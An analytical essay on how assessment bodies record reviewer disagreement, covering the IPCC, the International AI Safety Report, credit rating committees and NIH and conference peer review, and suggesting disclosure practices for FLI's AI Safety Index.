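O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The Rapid Disintegration of Projections*, interviewed authors and studied IPCC documents to find out why the IPCC gave no range for the West Antarctic Ice Sheet. No group of authors had agreed on one. New observations had undermined the old models, and no better models were ready. The researchers also found causes in how the IPCC had organised the work, including how it selected people for the writing groups and how those people worked together.

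In its Sixth Assessment, in 2021, the IPCC published a high estimate of sea level rise despite having little confidence in it. For a scenario with very high emissions, it projected a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100, with medium confidence. It added, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, because of deep uncertainty about how ice sheets behave. The high estimate drew on a structured survey of experts and on a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse. The summary's graph shows it as a separate dashed line above the main ranges.

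This follows the 2010 guidance closely. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to describe unlikely outcomes with severe consequences, and they reserve low-confidence findings for areas of major concern. A coastal planner can now see both the range the authors support and the higher outcome they can't exclude, and decide how cautious to be. The critics were only partly responsible for the change, since researchers had also produced fourteen more years of observations and better models.

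The dashed line, however, shows what might happen if certain poorly understood processes occur. It isn't a minority opinion, and a reader can't tell from it how many of the authors expect those processes to occur.

### Would minority reports help?

Some critics want the IPCC to make more room for open dissent. Mike Hulme, a geographer who has written extensively about the IPCC, argued in a 2013 essay that a scientific assessment doesn't need consensus to be authoritative. The most direct way to act on that view would be a minority report, in which authors who reject a finding explain why under their own names, much as dissenting judges do.

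A signed statement would let the people who disagree describe their view in their own words. Under the present rules, the lead authors describe the views they reject, and they may do so badly or briefly. A signed statement would also show that the dissent came from someone who had read the evidence and taken part in the discussion, which a critical newspaper article can't show.

Defenders of the current system can reply that the rules already require authors to include differing views, with the relevant arguments, and that a chapter is a better place for them than a separate document. In a chapter, the authors can set a dissenting argument next to the evidence against it. A separate report may look like half of the story even if one author in fifteen signed it. There is a political worry too. Delegates have already used the IPCC's careful uncertainty language as a tactic for stalling the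 adoption of reports, and a signed dissent would give them something more convenient to quote. (Experiments on how readers react to disagreement among experts bear on this, and a later section covers them.)

Minority reports might also have done little for the ice-sheet projection, the case that critics cite most, because a minority report requires a majority view. According to O'Reilly and colleagues, the authors had not agreed on any range for West Antarctica. If each author had written down a range, as the guidance later suggested, the IPCC could have published them all without needing a consensus or formal dissent, and readers could have seen how much the ranges differed.

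The political worry is smaller for a scorecard. FLI doesn't need nine companies to approve its summary line by line, so no company could use a reviewer's dissent to block publication. A company with a poor grade would still quote a reviewer who thought it deserved better.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report began at the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in 2023. An interim edition appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025, and the second in February 2026. Around a hundred experts contributed to each full edition, including an advisory panel with members nominated by about thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD.

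The International AI Safety Report divides authority differently from the IPCC, to which it is often compared. Governments nominate advisers for the AI report but don't approve its text line by line. In the 2025 edition, the independent experts had full discretion over the content, and Bengio, as chair, had ultimate responsibility for it. That edition carries a disclaimer that it doesn't represent the views of the chair, any particular individual in the writing or advisory groups, or any government that supported it.

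That disclaimer makes clear that the listed contributors haven't endorsed every sentence, a point the AI Safety Index leaves open. It doesn't identify which sentences each contributor would reject. The interim edition acknowledged that its contributors continued to disagree on several questions, "minor and major", about what AI can do, how dangerous it is and how to reduce the danger.

The full editions mostly present disagreement by describing the positions. On the risk that humans lose control of AI systems, the 2025 edition reports a broad consensus that the systems of the time lacked the necessary capabilities, but says that opinion on the next several years varies greatly: some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and some see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the harm would be severe. The 2026 edition does the same for employment.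 Some economists expect new jobs to make up for those AI eliminates, and others expect widespread automation to reduce employment and wages considerably.

Recording the disagreement is more informative than reporting an average, which might match nobody's view. The passage on loss of control also shows that people can favour the same precautions for different reasons. Someone who thinks loss of control is likely and someone who thinks it has a modest probability may both want companies to prepare for it, and further evidence about the probability might not change either recommendation.

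But "some" in these sentences could mean two experts out of a hundred, or sixty. The 2025 passage doesn't give the share that holds each view, and it isn't clear whether "experts" means the contributors or AI researchers in general. The ambiguity matters less on employment, because economists have published their disagreement and a reader can look it up. It matters more on loss of control, where a government might reasonably act differently if 5% of the contributors were alarmed rather than half of them. The report's organisers could find out the shares by asking the contributors to answer a few questions anonymously before drafting begins, and then print how many chose each answer.

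## How credit rating agencies handle dissent in rating committees

A credit rating is a letter grade for how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Three agencies, S&P Global Ratings, Moody's and Fitch, issue most of the world's ratings. Their process resembles the AI Safety Index's more closely than the IPCC's does, because a small group of experts studies an organisation and agrees on a letter grade. On the S&P and Fitch scale, grades run from AAA down to D for default. Each step, such as from A to A-, is called a notch.

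Credit rating agencies don't tell investors how a rating committee voted, and Fitch usually keeps no record of the votes. Governments regulate the agencies heavily, and supervisors can inspect their records, which are more extensive than those of a non-profit with seven volunteers.

### From recommendation to publication

Fitch Ratings' *The Rating Process* (2023) gives the fullest account of the procedure. Two analysts study the borrower, usually with its management's help, and write a "committee package" with a recommended rating, their reasons and an analysis of what could change the result. A committee of five to nine voting members then discusses the recommendation. One member chairs the meeting, and at least one must normally come from outside the team that covers that type of borrower or region.

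Fitch's rating committees look for consensus. At S&P, all eligible members vote, and the analyst's recommendation "does not determine the rating" (S&P Global Ratings, 2023). Moody's *Core Principles for the Conduct of Rating Committees* (2011) requires a majority vote. HR Ratings, a smaller agency, also uses majority voting and publishes the order in which members vote. It forbids senior members to pressure junior ones. FLI avoids this risk by having reviewers fill in separate forms.

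Committee members also see a recommendation before they decide, while FLI's reviewers don't. This probably pulls members towards the recommended rating, as with SaferAI's checkers, who saw a colleague's score before giving their own opinion. A published vote of seven to none would therefore be weaker evidence of agreement than seven identical grades from reviewers who worked alone.

After the decision, the agency tells the borrower the outcome and sends it a draft to check for factual errors and confidential information. Fitch generally allows at least 24 hours before publication. S&P's check typically took place within two business hours, according to S&P Global Ratings (2017). Borrowers can ask for an appeal. Fitch grants one only if the borrower provides relevant new information, while S&P also considers claims that it misapplied its criteria or made an analytical mistake.

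If an appeal changes the rating, Fitch announces that the borrower appealed and that the outcome changed, but it doesn't publish the original decision. Readers learn that two committees reached different results, but not how much the results differed. Since the second committee had new evidence, the change doesn't necessarily mean that anyone disagreed about the old evidence.

### What a dissenting member can do

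A Fitch rating committee member who can't accept the consensus must start an internal appeal. If there is no consensus, the chair must start one. A second committee, with at least two new members, normally meets within two business days. It considers the original package, the first committee's recommendation and a summary of the appeal. One of the new members can appeal again, and the next committee decides by majority if it can't reach consensus.

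This gives a strong objection a real chance of changing the outcome. As FLI describes its process, a reviewer who thinks the panel grade is badly wrong has no comparable procedure and can only move the average a little.

Fitch Ratings records individual votes and views only when a member appeals, so milder disagreement goes unrecorded. Suppose four of seven members favour BBB- and three favour BB+. The ratings are one notch apart, but BBB- is the lowest "investment grade" rating, and many funds are not allowed to buy anything below it. If the three are willing to accept BBB-, the committee has a consensus, and nobody could later find out from Fitch's records that the decision was close.

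Moody's 2011 policy calls for "full consideration of dissenting or controversial views" within the rating committee, but staff may not tell third parties, including the borrower, how the vote split or that an analyst disagreed with the result. They also shouldn't disclose the members' names or titles. Moody's classes all of this as confidential information.

The policy gives no reason for the secrecy, but there is an obvious one. An investor who knew that three of seven members wanted a lower rating might sell before the next review. That would be unwelcome to the borrower, which usually pays for the rating, but it also implies that the vote contains information investors would find useful. (Some central banks publish votes on decisions that move markets far more.)

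### Records for supervisors and disclosure to investors

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), in its consolidated text of January 2019, requires agencies to keep the names of the analysts who helped determine each rating and the people who approved it, along with internal files, work papers and communications related to the decision. Agencies must keep these records available to their supervisor, the European Securities and Markets Authority, for at least five years.

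In the United States, rule 17g-2 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires agencies to keep similar records for three years. For securities backed by pools of loans, an agency that relied heavily on a model must also record the reason for any material difference between its final rating and the one the model implied. The rule does not require a similar record when committee members disagree with each other.

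Neither the European nor the American list of records mentions votes. A supervisor can probably obtain votes as part of the work papers, but only if the agency wrote them down. The SEC's *Summary Report of Issues Identified in the Commission Staff's Examinations* (2008) found that agencies had not always documented even their committees' decisions.

| Information | Supervisors can see it | Investors can see it |
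|---|---|---|
| Analysts who took part and people who approved the rating | Yes | In the EU, the lead analyst and the main approver |
| Work papers | Yes | No |
| Votes and dissents | Only if the agency wrote them down | No |
| Committee discussion | If the agency recorded it | In the EU, a summary when a government's rating changes |
| Limits of the data and main assumptions | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier ratings of the same borrower | Yes | Yes, in the US after at most 12 or 24 months |

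The European rule on government ratings comes closest to requiring disclosure of a committee's deliberations. When an agency changes the rating of a state or a regional or local authority, it must publish a research report that includes "a summary of minutes" of the committee's meeting. The regulation doesn't require the summary to include votes or minority opinions. S&P typically states in its announcements that the chair gave every voting member an opportunity to speak, and refers readers to the published rationale for the committee's views. These announcements confirm that the meeting followed the procedure but don't disclose whether anyone objected.

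The European Union also requires every rating to name its lead analyst. The lead analyst may have recommended a different rating and lost the vote, but readers could easily take the published rating to be that analyst's opinion. Bengio's name beside the Index's average grades creates the same problem.

In the United States, the disclosure form published with each credit rating focuses on evidence and assumptions and does not cover votes or dissent. *§ 240.17g-7 Disclosure requirements*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the agency to describe the limits of its data, what could change the rating and by how much. The agency must also list up to five assumptions that would affect the rating most if they proved wrong, with examples of their effect. One person responsible for the rating must sign a statement that it is independent and was not influenced by other business activities.

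FLI could copy the list of assumptions without asking its reviewers to give up confidentiality. For example, it could state what Anthropic's grade in Safety Frameworks would be if the company paused development when its framework required it to, and what the grade would be if it didn't. That would help readers understand disagreements about what will happen, but not about how much a broken promise should count.

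### Split ratings

Disagreement between agencies becomes public when they rate the same borrower or bond differently, which is called a split rating. In August 2011, S&P lowered the United States from AAA to AA+. Moody's kept the country at its equivalent of AAA until May 2025, so for almost 14 years anyone could compare the two agencies' reasons. The split did not show whether members within either agency's committee disagreed.

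In *Rating Banks*, Donald Morgan (2002) used split ratings, where two agencies rate the same bond differently, to measure how hard companies are for outsiders to assess. If two agencies follow similar methods, they should differ more often over companies whose risks are hard to see. Morgan examined bonds issued in the United States between 1983 and 1993 and found that Moody's and S&P split more often over banks and insurers than over other companies. In those splits, the lower rating also came more consistently from the same agency. Among banks, loans and trading assets were associated with more disagreement. Outsiders struggle to judge the quality of a loan, and a bank can change its trading positions quickly.

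A wide spread in grades can reflect the company as well as the raters. If FLI's reviewers disagreed more about Google DeepMind than about Anthropic, one explanation would be that Google DeepMind is harder to assess from the available evidence. FLI would need to rule out the grading scale as the cause, because reviewers have less room to disagree about companies graded near F.

Investors also seem to care about split ratings. *Split Bond Ratings and Information Opacity Premiums* (Miles Livingston and Lei Zhou, 2010) compared bonds that Moody's and S&P rated differently with bonds of similar credit risk on which they agreed. The split-rated bonds paid about 0.07 percentage points more interest a year on average, or $350,000 a year on a $500 million bond. This small premium doesn't prove that investors reacted to the split itself. They may have noticed independently that the company was hard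 to understand, and so would have wanted a higher return even if neither agency had published a rating.

Published splits can also understate disagreement. A borrower that gets a low preliminary rating from one agency may hire another, and investors then see only the better rating. The European regulation makes this harder to hide by requiring agencies to disclose which borrowers sought an initial review or preliminary rating, including those that didn't buy a final one. AI companies can't choose their graders this way, because FLI grades them whether or not they cooperate.

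### How much depends on the analyst

A committee should reduce any one person's influence, but Cesare Fracassi, Stefan Petry and Geoffrey Tate (2016) found that some remains. In *Does Rating Analyst Subjectivity Affect Corporate Debt Pricing?*, they matched S&P, Moody's and Fitch ratings of American companies with the names of the analysts who covered each company.

Their method resembles the severity model in the opening section. In simplified form, the rating of firm $f$ by agency $a$ in quarter $t$ is

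$$r_{fat} = \theta_{ft} + \lambda_a + b_i + e_{fat},$$

where $\theta_{ft}$ is what the agencies' ratings of the firm have in common in that quarter, $\lambda_a$ is the agency's general leniency, $b_i$ is the leniency of the analyst covering the firm, and $e_{fat}$ is the remainder. If Ford's finances get worse, the change affects all three agencies and goes into $\theta_{ft}$. If one analyst rates Ford higher than the other agencies do, and is similarly generous to other companies, the difference goes into $b_i$.

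Fracassi and colleagues estimate that the analyst's identity accounts for roughly 30% of the variation in ratings that remains after allowing for each firm's general quality. The figure therefore doesn't apply to the whole gap between a AAA firm and a B firm. Pessimistic analysts also raised companies' borrowing costs, which later tended to fall, suggesting that the pessimism had been partly mistaken.

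Some of this may reflect how agencies assign analysts to companies. An agency that is privately worried about several companies might give them all to its toughest analyst, whose low ratings would then partly reflect those worries. Comparing agencies' ratings of a company in the same quarter controls for what they all know about it, but not for one agency's private suspicions.

Credit rating agencies don't disclose committee votes, but they name analysts in their reports, so researchers have been able to measure how lenient individual analysts are. Outsiders can't do the same for FLI's panel because FLI doesn't publish each reviewer's grades, even under anonymous codes.

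The researchers also found that analysts became more optimistic and less accurate the longer they covered a firm. European rules limit this risk by barring lead analysts from working on the same borrower for more than four years and then requiring a break of at least two. A scorecard could rotate its reviewers too. If the departing and arriving reviewers both graded the same edition, FLI could separate the effect of the new panel from changes at the companies.

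### Ratings of environmental, social and governance conduct

Several companies rate other companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct, such as their pollution, treatment of workers and board oversight. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six ESG raters and found that the correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54. For comparison, it gives a correlation of 0.99 between the credit ratings of Moody's and S&P.

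Split ratings can be common despite that high correlation. The credit scale has more than 20 notches, so two agencies can differ by one notch on many companies and still put them in nearly the same order. ESG raters, by contrast, often disagree about whether a company is among the better or worse ones.

To find out why, Berg and colleagues sorted 709 of the raters' indicators into common categories, estimated how much each category counted in each rater's overall score, and divided the disagreement into three sources:

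| Source | Example | Share of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Both raters assess labour practices, but one uses staff turnover and the other uses lawsuits | 56% |
| Scope | One rater includes lobbying and the other doesn't | 38% |
| Weight | Both include the same categories but count them differently | 6% |

Weight accounts for a small share of the disagreement, which is perhaps surprising because people often blame disagreement in ratings on different values. But choosing what to include is also partly a judgment about values, since a rater that omits lobbying has effectively given it a weight of zero. Scope and weight together account for 44% of the disagreement.

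These percentages would probably be different within FLI's panel. FLI gives its reviewers the same indicators and evidence, which removes many differences in scope and some in measurement. But it lets each reviewer choose the weights, so differences in weight could matter much more than they did among the ESG raters. Nobody outside FLI can check this without the individual grades and the weights behind them.

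The comparison applies better to differences between scorecards. FLI's Safety Frameworks domain, SaferAI's rating and AI Lab Watch overlap in subject but don't score the same things. Berg and colleagues' method could show how much of the difference comes from scope if each organisation published its scores and weights for individual items. FLI's reviewers give one letter per domain, so FLI would have to ask them for more detail.

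Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect". A rater who scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in others, beyond what the other raters' scores would suggest. This is evidence for the kind of halo effect that might explain why FLI's domain grades move together so closely. They could separate the rater effect from real differences between companies because they had several raters' scores for each category.

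### Judging AI companies without defaults

Borrowers eventually repay or default, so investors can check ratings against outcomes even if they never see how the rating committee voted. S&P Global Ratings publishes annual studies of how its ratings performed, and European rules require agencies to disclose default rates for each rating category every six months. If borrowers rated A default more often than those with the lower rating of BBB, investors can see that something is wrong with the agency's ratings.

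The check can reveal mistakes even when raters agree. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. S&P had also given top ratings to many similar securities, so a low spread between the agencies' ratings would have wrongly reassured investors. The same could happen on a panel of AI experts who all trust the same safety test.

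AI companies have no equivalent of a default. Some events could test parts of a grade, such as a security breach at a company that reviewers had praised for its security, but there are too few companies for default-style statistics. If a serious incident had a 2% chance of happening each year at a well-graded company and a 4% chance at a poorly graded one, three years would produce about 60 incidents among 1,000 well-graded companies and 120 among 1,000 poorly graded ones. With nine companies of one kind, the expected numbers would be about 0.5 and 1.1, so even three years without an incident would reveal little about which kind they were. Existential Safety grades concern catastrophes, and waiting for those to happen would defeat the purpose of the grade.

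A credit rating agency can argue that investors should judge it by its track record rather than its committee votes. FLI can't make that argument yet because there are no outcomes to check its grades against. Disagreement among its reviewers is therefore one of the few available signs of how reliable a grade is, though an imperfect one, since nobody can yet establish whether the lone reviewer who gave an F was right.

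Credit agencies also handle missing evidence differently from FLI. Fitch Ratings doesn't issue a rating if it lacks enough information, and withdraws an existing one if it no longer has enough. FLI instead gave DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral an F in governance, largely because evidence was missing. Refusing to grade them would have been more candid about the uncertainty, but it would also have let a company avoid an F by publishing nothing. FLI could avoid both problems by keeping the F for poor disclosure and marking the company's treatment of whistleblowers as unrated.

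## How peer review discloses disagreement between reviewers

Scientific peer review also lacks a quick check on its judgments, such as a loan default provides for a credit rating. A journal that rejects a good paper, or a funding agency that turns down a good project, may never find out. But journals and funding agencies make thousands of similar decisions, so researchers have been able to compare reviewers' judgments, sometimes by giving the same work to two separate panels. Panels whose members agree with each other often disagree with other panels about the same work.

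### What authors, editors and the public see

At a traditional journal, an editor asks two or three specialists for written reports and then decides whether to publish. Readers see only the finished paper, which is less than other systems disclose, so they can't tell whether every reviewer admired it or the editor published it over a reviewer's objections.

| | Authors or applicants see | The editor or programme sees | The public sees |
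|---|---|---|---|
| Closed journal review | Unsigned reports | Reports, reviewers' names and confidential remarks | The paper, if the journal publishes it |
| Nature | Unsigned reports | Reports, reviewers' names and confidential remarks | Reports and authors' replies for published papers |
| eLife | Each review and a joint assessment | Reviews, names and the reviewers' discussion | Each review and the joint assessment |
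| ICLR, a conference | Every review and score | Reviews, scores and private discussion | Every review and score, even for rejected papers |
| US National Institutes of Health | Critiques and the panel's average score | The same critiques and score | Which applications received money |

Nature automatically publishes referees' reports and authors' replies for research papers submitted on or after 16 June 2025 (Nature, 2025). Authors had been able to opt in since 2020. Nature Communications, a journal from the same publisher, made publishing these files optional in 2016 and compulsory in 2022, according to The Scientist's *Transparent Peer Review*. Referees remain anonymous unless they choose to sign.

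According to the publisher's announcement, *Transparent peer review (TPR) now standard for all newly submitted research papers* (2025), the policy covers only papers that Nature accepts. The published files therefore include reports from referees who opposed a paper that was accepted, but omit all reports on rejected papers. As a result, they probably understate how often referees disagree about a paper's quality.

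eLife, a biology journal, stopped accepting or rejecting papers after review in 2023. Once it has sent a paper to reviewers, it publishes the paper with their individual reviews and a short joint assessment. The editor and reviewers write the assessment together and choose from a fixed list of words, such as "solid" or "incomplete" for the strength of the evidence. Like the IPCC's vocabulary, these words summarise a group's judgment. Unlike the IPCC, eLife prints what each member of the group wrote, so a reader can check whether "solid" conceals a reviewer with serious doubts.

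The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, runs its reviewing on OpenReview, a website that publishes each review's text, overall rating and confidence level under a code instead of the reviewer's name. ICLR counted 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers for its 2026 conference. An area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers, then writes a "meta-review" that explains the recommended decision. If one reviewer gave a paper a 2 and another gave it an 8, readers can see both scores and how the area chair dealt with them.

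Readers can't tell whether a reviewer who gave a paper a 2 is harsh with everyone, because each reviewer has a different code on each paper. This protects reviewers, since a list of the papers one person reviewed would make that person easier to identify. But it also prevents readers from checking how harsh a reviewer is, which they could do for FLI's panel if its reviewers had fixed codes.

Even so, the public scores have let outsiders study the conference without its help. In *An Open Review of OpenReview*, Tran and colleagues (2020) analysed submissions from 2017 to 2020 and found signs that papers from prestigious institutions had an advantage in the final decisions, even after allowing for the reviewers' scores. Outsiders could not run a similar check on how FLI turns reviewers' remarks into findings.

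### NIH's rules for scores outside the range

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, has unusually explicit rules for outliers. At least three members of a panel, known as a study section, write critiques of each application and score it from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then meets to discuss the applications with better preliminary scores. After the discussion, every eligible member scores the application, including those who wrote no critique. NIH averages these scores to one decimal place and multiplies the result by ten.

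Before the vote, the assigned reviewers state their final scores, which set a range. Under NIH's *Reviewer Guide* of January 2026, a member who wants to score outside that range and hasn't spoken in the discussion must give a reason, but may not reopen the debate. The chair asks whether anyone wants to go outside the range and why, a question included in NIH's *Study Section Cheat Sheet*.

Suppose the assigned reviewers give final scores of 2, 3 and 3, and the panel has 20 voting members. A member who thinks the experiment can't work wants to give a 6, and must briefly explain why. If seven members then vote 2 and twelve vote 3, the lone 6 raises the final score from 26 to 28. This effect is small, but the applicant and the funding staff may learn of the objection.

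The requirement to record disagreement is older. In its orientation for reviewers, NIH (2018) states that anyone with an outlying score must have voiced their concerns during the discussion, so that the summary statement, which goes to the applicant and NIH staff, can reflect them. NIH's guidance list still included this orientation in September 2026. In *Chair orientation*, an archived guide, NIH tells chairs that members need not agree on a score, but that the reasons for their differences must be clear and included in the statement.

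These rules ensure that a dissenter has given a reason, which an average or standard deviation can't provide, but they don't require a separate minority report. FLI also collects reviewers' reasons, but it doesn't promise to publish the explanation for an outlying grade.

The range may also discourage dissent. A member who votes 2 or 3 doesn't have to explain the vote, while one who votes 6 has to explain it in front of colleagues, often about an application that others have studied more closely. Some observers have suspected that the assigned reviewers' first scores largely settle the result. *An Analysis of Preliminary and Post-Discussion Priority Scores for Grant Applications* (2010) tested this on NIH data and found that the meeting made a practical difference for a little over 13% of applications.

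After a lapse in government funding in 2025 created a backlog, NIH replaced the paragraphs summarising each panel's debate with bullet points and one sentence on "the degree of consensus in the committee vote". NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) extends this format to the round for January 2027, which has more than 35,000 applications. Panels will discuss 30–35% of applications in most meetings, down from about half. The rest will get three written critiques but no final panel score.

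The one sentence on consensus is a modest disclosure, but more than FLI gives. FLI could write such a sentence for each of its 54 domain grades in an afternoon, without revealing any individual reviewer's grade.

### A proposal to withhold the average

In August 2026, NIH proposed to stop releasing the panel's average score too. Under its *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), panels would still vote and NIH would still compute a score. Applicants, programme staff and advisory councils would still receive the critiques, but they would see only a category instead of the score: "most competitive" for the top quarter of scores, "competitive" for the next quarter, and "not discussed" for the rest.

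NIH argues that scores distinguish imperfectly between applications and that staff rely on them too much. This complaint is reasonable because the scores are more precise than they are reliable, and it also applies to FLI's second decimal place. But two applications with nearly identical scores can fall into different categories, just as they can receive different letter grades. A category also hides whether the panel agreed. If staff rely too much on the average, NIH could print the spread beside it to show them how cautiously to treat each score.

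Critics worry that NIH staff would gain discretion. DrugMonkey, a pseudonymous scientist who has served on NIH panels, reports in the post *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (2026) that many people in the field responded negatively. DrugMonkey puts the recent success rate at about 13% of applications, down from about 20%. At that rate, the top category would contain nearly twice as many applications as NIH could fund, and staff would have to choose among them without scores. DrugMonkey also suggests that staff may already have chosen this way in 2026, but bases this partly on memory of one panel.

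### Two committees, the same papers

The organisers of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), another large machine-learning conference, have twice measured how much a decision on a paper depends on who makes it. In 2014, the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, split the reviewers into two committees and had both decide independently on about a tenth of the submissions. In 2021, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment with more papers.

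| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two independent decisions | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | about 39% | about 35% |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | about half | about half |

The random figures use the same chance calculation as kappa, in which each committee accepts as many papers as it actually did but picks them at random. In 2014 the committees accepted 44 and 43 of the 166 papers, so random picks would be expected to produce disagreement on 39% of them. The real committees disagreed only about a third less often.

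In 2014, the two committees agreed on 101 rejections and only 22 acceptances. A paper accepted by one committee had a roughly even chance of being rejected by the other, while a paper rejected by one had an 82% chance of being rejected by both.

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) returned to the data. They separated each score into the paper's quality, the reviewer's general severity and a subjective remainder, much like the model of grades described earlier. About half of the variation in scores was subjective. The reviewers' scores predicted later citations to some extent among rejected papers, but not among accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the process identified poor papers well but did badly at identifying good ones. The conclusion about good papers is less secure, because citations are an imperfect measure of quality and acceptance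 also makes a paper more visible.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer et al., 2023) found no evidence that reviewing had become more arbitrary, although submissions had increased roughly fivefold. No machine-learning conference appears to have published another experiment of this kind in 2025 or 2026, when submissions grew much further.

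### Intraclass correlation

Grant studies often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which measures how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between applications. Write the score that reviewer $i$ gives application $j$ as $x_{ij} = \mu + q_j + e_{ij}$, where $\mu$ is the general average, $q_j$ is how much better or worse application $j$ is than average, and $e_{ij}$ is everything specific to that reviewer's score. Then

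$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

If the reviewers always agree, $\sigma_e^2$ is 0 and the ICC is 1. An ICC of 0 means that two scores for one application are no more alike than scores for two different applications.

To estimate it, let $s_m^2$ be the variance of the applications' average scores and $s_w^2$ the typical variance of the scores within one application. With $k$ reviewers per application, reviewer noise alone gives the averages a variance of about $s_w^2/k$. A researcher therefore subtracts $s_w^2/k$ from $s_m^2$ to estimate $\sigma_q^2$, and uses $s_w^2$ as the estimate of $\sigma_e^2$. In small samples the estimate of $\sigma_q^2$ can be negative, and researchers usually report it as 0.

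The average of several reviewers is more reliable than one reviewer. For $k$ reviewers, the reliability of their average is

$$\frac{k \cdot \mathrm{ICC}}{1 + (k-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}}.$$

If the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.3, averaging three reviewers' scores gives a reliability of 0.56, and averaging seven gives 0.75. A panel can therefore produce a fairly stable average even when any two members disagree a lot, provided their errors are independent.

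### The NIH applications that reviewers couldn't tell apart

*Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications* (Pier et al., 2018) reports a study in which 43 experienced reviewers assessed 25 real cancer-research applications under NIH procedures. The estimated intraclass correlation (ICC) for scores before discussion was 0, and the upper end of its confidence interval was only 0.14. On average, two scores for the same application were no closer than scores for two different applications.

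The researchers also counted the strengths and weaknesses in the written critiques. Each reviewer tended to give worse scores to the applications in which they listed more weaknesses. But different reviewers gave very different scores for similar lists of weaknesses. For example, "minor concerns" might mean a 2 to one reviewer and a 4 to another. FLI's descriptions of its letter grades could lead to the same problem.

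An important limitation of the study is that NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, 16 at the first attempt and nine after revision, so the reviewers saw none of the weak ones. If applications are nearly equal in quality, $\sigma_q^2$ is close to 0 and so is the ICC, however careful the reviewers are. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) showed this in *When Zero May Not Be Zero*, using NIH scores and data from another organisation. Their reliability estimates were above 0.6 for the full range of applications, but often fell to zero when they kept only the best ones.

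Both results can be true, because reviewers can separate good applications from bad ones but can barely rank the good ones. A funder that supports only 13% of applications needs to rank them.

The same effect would appear in the AI Safety Index. Suppose seven reviewers graded a domain, their average grades matched the nine companies' overall scores for Summer 2026, and the grades for each company had a standard deviation of 0.7. The ICC would be about 0.57 across all nine companies but only about 0.07 across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, even though the reviewers differ by the same amount in both calculations. If FLI published only an ICC for the whole Index, it would mostly reflect the gap between Anthropic's and Mistral's scores, and readers might trust the order of the top three more than they should. The standard deviation for each company would be more useful.

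### Agreement inside the panel

Discussion can make a panel's scores converge without making the result more reliable. In a hypothetical case, two panels of three reviewers score one application on NIH's scale:

| | Before discussion | Average | After discussion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 2, 3, 5 | 3.3 | 2, 2, 3 | 2.3 |
| Panel B | 2, 4, 5 | 3.7 | 4, 5, 5 | 4.7 |

In panel A, an enthusiast persuades the other reviewers, while in panel B a critic does. The range of scores within each panel falls from 3 points to 1, so a reader who saw only one panel's final scores would think the matter was settled. But the gap between the two panels' averages grows from 0.3 points to 2.3.

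Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) observed this pattern in *'Your Comments Are Meaner Than Your Score'*. They had four panels of experienced NIH reviewers assess the same applications, and filmed the meetings. After discussion, reviewers on the same panel agreed more, but the panels agreed less with one another. The recordings suggest that one reason is that each panel developed its own scoring standard. Members often commented on what a score ought to mean, for instance by pointing out that a colleague's criticism sounded harsher than their score. With only four panels, the study can't show how often this happens or how large the effect usually is.

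Evidence from Finland supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. In *Panel Discussion Does Not Improve Reliability of Peer Review for Medical Research Grant Proposals*, Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly divided 30 reviewers into two panels that assessed the same 65 proposals. After discussion, agreement between the panels was only 0.23, measured by a version of kappa that counts larger differences more heavily. It was also 0.23 when the researchers averaged the reviewers' initial scores instead, so discussion neither increased nor reduced agreement between the panels.

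Discussion may still be worth having, because it can catch factual errors and produces reasons that applicants can use. But the spread of scores after a discussion is a poor guide to how far another panel might have differed. NIH's new sentence on consensus has this weakness because it describes the final vote. FLI's reviewers fill in separate forms, so the spread in their grades would be more informative than the spread after an NIH meeting. If FLI adds a discussion, it should keep the grades reviewers gave beforehand.

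### The exposure of reviewers' names

On November 27, 2025, ICLR learned that a bug in OpenReview let outsiders retrieve the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it in about an hour. By then, someone had collected the details of more than 10,000 ICLR papers, 45% of the conference, and the data was circulating. ICLR found the next morning that one person had posted comments identifying reviewers on 600 papers.

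Reviewers then faced harassment, intimidation and offers of bribes from people who were neither authors nor reviewers, and ICLR also heard of attempts at collusion between authors and reviewers. The bug had existed for about three weeks, since the period for authors to reply to reviews began, and somebody may have exploited it from November 11. ICLR therefore couldn't tell which recent score changes were honest.

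ICLR froze the discussion, restored every review and score to its state before the authors' replies, and gave each paper a new area chair. The reset also erased legitimate changes. If a good reply had persuaded a reviewer to raise a 4 to a 6, the score went back to 4, and the new area chair had to infer from the discussion what the reviewer would have done. It also banned the person who spread the names and rejected the papers of authors and reviewers who had tried to collude.

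ICLR later reported that decisions followed reviewers' opinions about as closely as in earlier years, and took this as a sign that the remedy worked. That is reassuring about the general pattern, but many individual papers could still have received different decisions than they otherwise would have. Measuring how many would require a second committee to judge the same papers.

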